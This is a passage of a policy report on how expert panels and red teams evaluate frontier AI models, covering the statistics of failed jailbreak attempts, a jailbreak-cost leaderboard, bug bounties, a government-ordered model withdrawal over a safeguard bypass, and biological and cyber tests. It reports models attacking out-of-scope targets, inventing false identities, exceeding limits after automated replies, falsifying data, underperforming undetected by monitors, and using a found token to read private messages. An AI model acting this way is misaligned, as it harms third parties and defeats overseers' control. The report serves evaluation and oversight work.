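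A panel must make many predictions before its accuracy can be judged fairly. Suppose it gives an 80 percent chance to each of 20 independent events. If the panel is well calibrated, about 16 should happen, but 14 or fewer will happen about one time in five by luck alone. Fourteen is also the expected number if the true chance is 70 percent. The panel should therefore answer many questions about each model. These should cover several subjects, because one surprise about a model can make a whole group of related predictions wrong.

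The same method can test how well a panel interprets evidence. The red team would give the panel half its results and ask members to predict the other half. Judgments about whether an ability would matter in the world are harder to score because the worst outcomes are rare. The nearest substitutes for those outcomes are experiments with human participants and records of real attacks.

Officials could use the scores to decide where they can rely on documents and where they need an attack. If a panel reliably predicted hacking scores but not jailbreaks, for instance, a government could have its testers concentrate on attacking the safeguards. The United States could start by asking specialists to predict the results of the Commerce Department's past evaluations from the documents, without having seen those results. Models that developers never released would make the fairest test, since panel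 members are less likely to know how they performed.

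## What it means when a red team finds nothing

Scoring a panel against a red team assumes that the red team got the right answer. That assumption is safe when testers break a model, because one success proves that a weakness exists. It is less safe when they fail, because even many failed attempts only limit how common a weakness can be or how easily someone could find it.

### What 300 failures still allow

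Suppose every attempt to get past a model's safeguards has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 failed attempts, the limit is about 1 percent.

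Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to a 1983 article in a medical journal and applies it to AI.

The true rate may be far below 1 percent, or zero. But if it were 1 percent and attackers made a million attempts, about 10,000 would succeed. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million failed attempts in a row.

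Kaur nevertheless argues that critics have become too dismissive of clean results. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent or 0.5 percent of a certain kind of prompt. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same result favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.3. A test of this size is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

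A single harmful answer proves that the model can fail, but not that it fails often. At a 1 percent failure rate, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so getting only one is evidence that the rate is lower.

The number of clean results a government needs depends on how much worse it considers releasing an unsafe model than delaying a safe one. Kaur considers an official who thinks it is 100 times worse and that the two rates are equally likely. To justify release, that official would need 915 clean results if the higher rate is 1 percent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

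### Why the bound fails when attackers adapt

Test prompts are rarely independent, because designers often write many versions of the same request. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with slightly correlated results, and each prompt provides less than a third of the information an independent prompt would. Three hundred failed attempts would then count as roughly 88 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent.

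Skilled red-teamers choose each attempt based on the last, so their attempts are even less independent. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. By the exact formula, one failed campaign rules out only success rates above 95 percent. After five failed campaigns by teams working independently, the next team's chance of success could still be as high as 45 percent.

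Real attackers also adapt, and may use methods the testers never tried. Even a million failed attempts with one set of methods put no upper limit on how often a different method would work.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if officials know how good the team is. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the team first attacks a system known to have the weakness. Suppose a team breaks 90 percent of dangerously weak systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. When it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the team instead breaks 85 percent of acceptable systems, the odds rise only 1.5-fold. Kaur found that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them.

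The official's starting estimate also matters. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reported that AISI's red team had broken every system it had tested. An official might reasonably begin 95 percent sure that skilled attackers could find a universal jailbreak in the next model too. After a ninefold drop in the odds, the official should still be about 68 percent sure.

### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the research organisation that had tested ChatGPT Agent, published a leaderboard that measures safeguards by the cost of defeating them. For the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models. Software created 1,000 of the attacks by randomly combining methods from a mostly public collection, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

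The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more, and dropped any attack that worked on fewer than half. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of a domain's 72 requests.

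| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are estimates, but those for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower limits. The average cost of finding a jailbreak is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. After 1,000 independent failures, the upper limit on that chance is 0.3 percent by the rule of three. If an attempt cost $30, finding a jailbreak would cost at least $10,000 on average. The true cost could be slightly higher or a thousand times higher, or there could be no jailbreak to find. FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for redundant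 attacks.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI said of the $14,000 figure, "That is not a certificate of safety." The figure applies to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. Expert guidance raised the share of successful attacks from about 6 to 77 percent for Grok 4.5, and from about 2 to 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These attacks are often more powerful, and an attacker who uses them might spend much less than $14,000.

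The automated grader also missed 23.6 percent of the successful answers in a human-checked sample. If it missed them evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent, so some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. The researchers found no sign that this changed the ranking, which is plausible given the gap between the models, but the possible undercount makes the two zeros less reassuring. On the other hand, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may have been less useful to an attacker than they looked.

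FAR.AI therefore treats its test as a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks defences that other developers already use, but passing does not rule out weaknesses the test did not cover.

### What testers found in Fable 5 before launch

Fable 5 had also done well before its launch, when the testing was longer and more varied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a set of offensive cyber tasks that its less capable models could usually complete. Anthropic chose these tasks so that a failed attack would show that the safeguards had worked, not that the task was too hard.

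Anthropic and Gray Swan, a security company, ran two bug bounties. The public one had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two participants each found a method that worked, but only on one of the simpler tasks. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

The larger number comes from the public bounty, where participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only the private bounty used Fable 5 itself. If the attempts had been independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the success rate of 0.003 percent for universal jailbreaks in the public bounty and 0.15 percent for jailbreaks of any kind in the private one. But the attempts were not independent, and the rules made attacks harder by barring participants from using highly automated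 methods or returning to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards had blocked them. Anthropic disclosed both restrictions.

Other testers got further:

- Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. Another five days' search for a universal jailbreak failed.
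- Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.
- Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5 percent of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.
- AISI needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew out single answers about offensive hacking. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably complete long tasks. It called these interim results from a compressed testing window, and was still testing when Fable 5 launched.

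Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by the best red-teamers, but had never expected them to be perfect. On launch day, the card stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that several had found narrower ones.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

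Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

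On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 pm they gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat they did not explain. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. Sexton noted that the officials Amazon alerted had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

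Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but talks stalled on Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and four days later it lifted the remaining controls. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's method.

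### How serious the bypass was

Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the problem serious but easy to fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had not dismissed the flaw as isolated, and had instead fixed it or paused access.

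Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. The company argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if officials applied the same standard to every developer. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had done the kind of work that defenders need from it.

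Anthropic and the officials were partly judging different things. Anthropic judged what the bypass had produced, and it found that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration, which is good evidence that the output was minor. Officials seem to have worried about what the bypass might produce if someone developed it further, since Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Tests on weaker models can't settle that. But the government never published evidence that the method reached anything more dangerous, and by Anthropic's account, CAISI's testers thought even the original safeguards were extremely strong.

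Other concerns may have influenced the decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, and that Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by giving more organisations access to Mythos. Some reports mentioned a fear that a China-linked group might gain access. That claim rests on anonymous sources, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised it with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

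The return of Fable 5 does not show who was right, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had changed the safeguards and made new commitments. As Sexton pointed out, the government did not explain what had made the model safe enough.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
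- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first two. With a shared scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but each would have had to say where it differed. Amazon's finding is consistent with the testing before launch. Testers had looked mainly for a universal jailbreak and found none, and Amazon did not find one either. The government acted because of a narrower weakness, of a kind the system card had already disclosed.

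### Other ways to miss a danger

Even a careful test can miss an ability if elicitation is weak. Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 failed to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the older Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. AISI drew no strong conclusion from the failure, and said that higher limits on the text a model can process would probably improve results in its simulations. Even ten failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of 26 percent.

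Filters can hide an ability from outside testers who have only the public version. On a benchmark that measures how far a model can exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Mythos 5 gained full control of the target in more than half of the test environments. The extra safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, flagged 407 of its 410 attempts. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have learned very little about what the model could do if someone got past the filters.

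*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent testers in June. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when the older Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge. In some of Anthropic's products, the switch to the older model appeared only in a separate log, so a careless tester could have credited one model with the other's answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

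A clean result can also go out of date. After a release, users build better tools for the model, attackers share new methods, and the developer may strengthen or weaken the safeguards. When Fable 5 launched, AISI was already modifying its attack on the model and thought the changes might let the attack complete long tasks. An update can also strengthen safeguards in one domain while those in others get weaker. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in each of the other four domains. Reports of a clean result should therefore give the version tested and the date, and officials should ask for a new test after any major change.

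Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better, or perform worse, than it would in ordinary use.

### Whether a panel can repair a false negative

A panel can give less weight to a weak test. It can ask how many independent campaigns the testers ran, whether they succeeded against a positive control, and whether they tested the version being released. Before the launch of Fable 5, a panel could have noticed that most of the bounty attempts targeted another model, and that AISI had made progress within hours and was still working. It could reasonably have warned officials that someone would probably find a narrow bypass soon after launch, and asked them to decide in advance how to respond.

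When panel members discount a poor test, they return to what they believed before it, so those who thought a danger unlikely still think so. The biosecurity experts who expected no model to match top virologists until after 2030 needed a good test to correct their forecast, since discarding a bad one would have left it unchanged.

A panel can sometimes tell that a test probably missed something. When a new model fails a task that its weaker predecessor completed, as Mythos 5 did on the industrial control system, the likeliest explanations include poor elicitation, an early checkpoint and bad luck. Members can see the discrepancy by comparing the two reports, but they can't determine from them which explanation is right or what the model would have done with a better set-up. Reading reports wouldn't have produced Amazon's bypass either. A panel that suspects a false negative has to ask for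 more testing, and if there isn't time before the launch, it should report the danger as untested.

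## Which dangers each method can detect

How much a panel or a red team can detect depends on the danger. Testers can attack a copy of a company's network to see whether they get in. Some dangers go untested because there isn't enough time or because trying them would be unsafe. Testers can't wait five years to learn whether a chatbot has made its users lonelier, for example, or release a virus to find out whether a model's advice was good.

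| Danger | Expert panel | Red-team test | What both tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Fair: members can judge whether a laboratory success matters against defended systems, but can't work out a new model's skill from documents | Strong: a computer can check whether the attack worked | How attackers and defenders will behave once many people have the model |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Fair: specialists know which steps stop real attackers, but have forecast models' abilities badly | Fair: testers can draw out dangerous answers, but can't carry them out | Whether a person with the model's help would succeed at the bench |
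| Harmful action by the model itself | Fair: members can find holes in a developer's safety case, but see only the misconduct that someone recorded | Fair: one bad act proves that misconduct can happen, but its frequency depends on the scenario | Rare misconduct in situations nobody has simulated |
| Slow or social harms | Weak to fair: members can name a harm early, but can't say how large it will be | Weak: the test ends before the harm appears | Effects that build up over months in many people |
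| Dangers nobody has listed | Fair: members can describe a danger without having to reproduce it | Weak: testers mostly look for what their instructions name | Anything outside the experience of everyone involved |

### Cyberattacks

Testers can automate much of the scoring of computer attacks because an attack either gives the attacker control or it doesn't. ExploitGym, an academic benchmark that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, contains 869 challenges. In each one, the model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack on another computer. It must then run its own commands on that computer to retrieve a freshly generated code. The model gets no credit for partial progress or for a persuasive but wrong answer.

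Automated marking can still make mistakes. The code proves that the model got in, but not how, so a second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI found that another benchmark's public marking program could not reliably identify the cause of the flaws that models reported, and added its own AI judge.

A model's memory of its training data can also inflate its score. Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark, and OpenAI suspects that it already knew some of the flaws from training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and got in that way. OpenAI built a second version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

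Expert panels are useful when officials need to interpret red-team results. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can also receive the rating for complete attacks on hardened targets. The company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without hints. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Breaking the operating system's core took less than 12 hours.

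Irregular, an outside security company, got a less dramatic result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Checking that conclusion requires human judgment, which a computer can't replace, about whether two broken targets are good evidence about "many" systems and what counts as hardened. Someone also has to ask why the two sets of tests differ. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at its highest effort setting, which may partly explain the difference. A panel of security specialists could settle most of these questions by interviewing both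 teams. OpenAI took the cautious reading and strengthened its safeguards, but another developer with the same results might have argued that its model fell short of the Critical level.

Specialists can also say which targets are at risk when a model succeeds in a laboratory test. In Irregular's short challenges, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, but only 52 percent of the time at evading detection. A bank whose staff monitor its network day and night might catch such an attacker, while a small hospital might not.

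### Biological and chemical weapons

Testers can't be allowed to make a weapon to check whether a model's instructions work, so they use proxies, which are safer tasks that seem to need the same skills. Experts then grade the model's answers.

OpenAI rates a model "High" in this field if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company thinks novices mostly get stuck on practical laboratory work, so it tests whether models can work out why experiments failed. For Astra, it compared four scores with thresholds based on how well human experts did.

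| Question set | Threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four tests outright. Its result on hands-on knowledge depends on how refusals are scored. Judging from the percentages, it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined to fully answer another 16. It beat the experts if it knew all 16 of those answers, but fell well short of them if it knew none. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability, and applied the safeguards it requires at the High level. An official comparing two models needs to know how each developer counted refusals.

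The next level, also called Critical, covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. The tests here are less direct proxies for the danger. In one, the model predicts how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve, and in another, how small changes affect a human protein. Astra stayed below the threshold in all four tests. OpenAI said that the thresholds for three of them were difficult to set and based those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a kind of panel had influenced the result before any test began. If those experts set the thresholds too high, even a perfectly run test would miss the danger.

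Proxies can also have flaws that only a close reader will catch. OpenAI is retiring a test in which models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. The testers did not tell the models how many of the five candidates were correct, but some early checkpoints worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that only one was.

Expert grading still leaves some doubt about what a model can do. On one test of a dangerous skill, a version of Astra without refusal training gave the first answer to receive full marks from SecureBio. SecureBio's reviewers then raised concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, and could not say whether it would work in practice.

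OpenAI gives less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore receive too low a rating. A chemist on a panel could point this out from the list of tests alone, but finding out whether Astra is such a model would require new tests.

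Results also depend on which attacker the testers assume. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argued that evaluators often leave this assumption unstated, and proposed describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Help that is useless to a beginner may save a government laboratory months of work. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

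GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that officials have trouble comparing developers' biological tests because the methods, baselines and reports differ. It also found that developers pay less consistent attention to special arrangements such as trusted access programmes, even though these can change a model's biological risk. A red team that attacks only the public version won't test these arrangements, but a panel can ask for a list of everyone who gets a different version.

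### RAND's red-team study and what followed

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation published an early attempt to measure the danger directly, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Twelve teams of three people played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility.

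The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the plans that teams made with a model and those they made without one. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what anyone could find online.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models date from 2023, and twelve teams were too few to detect anything but a large effect. The teams also wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so the study could not measure whether anyone could have carried the plans out.

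Later research is mixed. SecureBio has since measured Astra at 57.8 percent on the virology test where o3 beat the experts in 2025. But the laboratory trial that year found no measurable benefit to novices. Both the trial and the RAND study used older models, so neither is good evidence about a model released today.

### Uplift studies

The RAND exercise and the laboratory trial were both uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random, so any large difference in success probably comes from the model. Officials want to know whether a model would help someone do harm, and an uplift study comes closer to showing this than a jailbreak or a test score does.

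For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. Together, the interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them on biology, and described ten kinds of difficulty.

A study measures how well people use a model now, but an official deciding whether to release it wants to know how well they will use it in a few years. Researchers can also test only one or a few ways of causing a harm, because no trial could cover them all. A model that gives no help with those may still help with others.

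Finding suitable participants is hard too. Real attackers don't volunteer, so students and professionals with different motives stand in for them. Participants' skill with AI also varies. One practitioner thought a complete novice might gain almost nothing from a model at first but succeed with it after six months of practice.

Researchers then have to decide what the comparison group may use. Many everyday tools now include AI, so the measured benefit depends on which tools they allow. People in that group can also cheat more easily than patients in a drug trial, who usually can't get the drug. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10 to 30 percent. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's rate rises to 15 percent, and the researchers will measure a benefit of 15 percentage points instead of the true 20.

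The model may change during the study. One practitioner noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Participants inevitably know they are using AI, so some of the effect may come from their expectations of it.

Readers often can't tell how a study was run. Practitioners complained that developers may not report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Comparing results over time is even harder, because testing a newer model requires new participants, who may by then be more used to AI.

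Several of these problems, including cheating in the comparison group, inexperienced users and untested routes, make a model look less helpful than it is. Small samples can also hide a real effect. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. If a model doubled novices' success rate from 10 to 20 percent, a study would need about 400 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, so a study with 110 would usually miss it. A result of "no measurable uplift" therefore deserves the same caution as a red team's failure to find a jailbreak.

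Practitioners suggested that developers keep one version of a model fixed until a study ends. They also suggested that researchers give the comparison group laptops that block AI tools, and let participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty. A panel can help before the study starts by choosing the route to test and saying how large a benefit would change its advice.

Common rules for these studies are still being developed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, and the conference version of its framework contains 33 guidelines. On 24 November CAISSI published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801, 2026). The public can comment on it until 22 February, so it isn't yet a settled standard.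 For release decisions, the most valuable rule would be to require every report to state the model version, the time allowed and what the comparison group could use.

### Harmful action by the model itself

A model may also do damage that nobody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking, which separates this danger from misuse.

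AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for such behaviour, and OpenAI reported the results in the model's system card. AISI built the test after other models had attacked real open-source software projects. The test gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra tried to reach, so Astra could not harm a real system.

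In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. In some of these runs, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented false identities to deceive the project's developers. AISI then changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, and the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

The drop from 12 percent to 0.4 percent is partly good news, because an operator who states the limits clearly can prevent most of this behaviour. But operators can't think of every limit in advance, and the agencies' definition also counts implicit limits. In a subset of runs that AISI thought especially likely to go wrong, Astra considered the permitted scope every time and still often went beyond it. It often tried to ask for permission (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27 percent).

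Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it knows to be fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about the real world. AISI was still investigating this when the card came out. It noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

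### Why frequency is harder to measure than ability

One confirmed success proves that a model can do something. To estimate how often it will misbehave, testers need a fair sample of the situations it will meet, and nobody has a list of those. The system card gives very different figures for Astra, depending on the situation:

- In simulated office work, it looked for a way round a warning or barrier in 19 percent of runs.
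- In AISI's simulation, it attacked outside targets in 12 percent of runs, or 0.4 percent under the clearer instructions.
- In a simulated research task by Apollo Research, it falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs.
- When OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks, monitors flagged a serious unrequested action in 0.063 percent.
- When a safety check had refused a command, it never tried to get round the refusal.
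- During very hard hacking tasks, it never attacked the forbidden targets that OpenAI had planted nearby.

None of these results is the model's true rate of misconduct. OpenAI's test and AISI's both gave Astra difficult hacking tasks and a tempting target that was out of bounds, yet OpenAI saw no attacks and AISI saw 60. An official who had read only OpenAI's test would have had good reason to feel reassured, although OpenAI warned that its result was limited evidence about other tasks.

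Rare misconduct also takes many runs to detect. In the replayed coding tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, about one in every 1,600. A tester who ran 500 such tasks would have a 73 percent chance of seeing no flags. OpenAI could compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which received 73 flags, only because it had a large store of real work to replay, and outside testers rarely have one.

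A model's awareness that it is being tested affects measures of how often it misbehaves more than measures of what it can do. A model that knows it is in a test can easily behave well, but it can't perform a hack that is beyond its ability. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its written reasoning in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the effort setting. For this reason, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction. A model can also deliberately do badly on ability tests. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model did so without alerting monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance.

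Finally, people disagree about what counts as dangerous. In one replayed task, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret password-like token inside a running service and used it to read the company's messages. OpenAI's monitor rated this as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object, but some users might see it as initiative. A computer can check whether a break-in succeeded, but it can't check whether the person in charge would have objected.

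Panels can help with that last problem by agreeing in advance on what counts as misconduct. They can also compare tests with conflicting results, such as the two hacking tests, and ask why they differ. But a panel learns about misconduct from records, which contain only what a person or a monitor noticed. That limit may get worse, since OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, largely because Astra writes less of it down.

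### Slow and social harms

Some harms, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, come from thousands of ordinary conversations that each look acceptable. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by having simulated users hold long conversations with the model and counting how many of its replies break OpenAI's policies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and on a separate one with stricter standards for users under 18.

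Tests that measure only what the model writes can miss a user gradually ceasing to see friends, because every reply could still comply with the policy. To measure that effect, researchers would have to follow many real users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use the model. They couldn't finish before a release, and it would be hard to keep the comparison group away from AI. A red team can do little to detect this harm, because there is no moment at which an attack succeeds.

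An expert panel may spot harms such as overreliance sooner than a red-team test would. A psychiatrist may have met patients who relied too heavily on an earlier model, and a teacher may have seen pupils stop trying to write. They can describe a likely harm and how it would happen without reproducing it. But their evidence is anecdotal, and they can't say whether the harm will affect one user in ten or one in ten thousand. Panel members also tend to know people like themselves, so they may overlook harms to other groups.

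Before a release, expert panels may be most useful for deciding what to monitor afterwards. If a panel names emotional reliance as a concern, the developer can start collecting data on it from the day of release, and officials can agree on what result would lead them to ask for changes.

### Dangers nobody has listed

A red team works from instructions that name a target and define success. This keeps the results comparable, but means the team mostly finds dangers that someone has already thought of. A panel can start from a broader question about what could go wrong.

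Analysts can widen the list of dangers to include laboratory accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on people who intend harm. AI may also lead more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories to work with dangerous materials, and some of them will make mistakes. A jailbreak test is unlikely to reveal this risk, because these users have harmless aims and may never need to get past a safeguard.

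Naming dangers is easier than choosing among them. Zhang mentions a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists more than 1,700 AI risks, and no government can test for all of them. A panel has to say which few deserve testing next, and it has little evidence for that choice until something has gone wrong.

Real incidents have often influenced which dangers evaluators test for more than either method has. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began to measure whether agents working on separate tasks look for one another. On hard hacking tasks, 43 percent of sampled GPT-5.6 Sol runs included some speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4 percent for Astra. OpenAI's staff had also noticed agents communicating with other agents that worked for the same user, and the company acknowledged that none of its tests measures this.

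Unexpected behaviour is detected only if someone is watching closely enough to notice it. Red teams can help if their terms allow them to investigate behaviour outside their instructions, and if they report oddities they can't explain. An expert panel could then compare oddities from several teams, since each might look trivial alone.

### What the American framework leaves out

The benchmark that Executive Order 14409 requires covers only cyber abilities, which are the easiest of these dangers to test automatically. CAISI's voluntary tests cover biological and chemical weapons and perhaps autonomous behaviour. Neither is known to cover laboratory accidents or slow and social harms.

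A cyber benchmark is a poor test of a model's conduct. Astra attacked outside targets during hacking challenges, but a benchmark that records only whether a model solved the challenge would not have detected those attacks.

The framework may cover more dangers than the order does, but outsiders can't check. In September the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that had requested them and sued. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed very little. Until officials publish the list of dangers they examine, a developer can truthfully say that its model has been through the government's review even if nobody checked whether the model could help make a nerve agent.

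## Time, money and the risk that the newest model is barely tested

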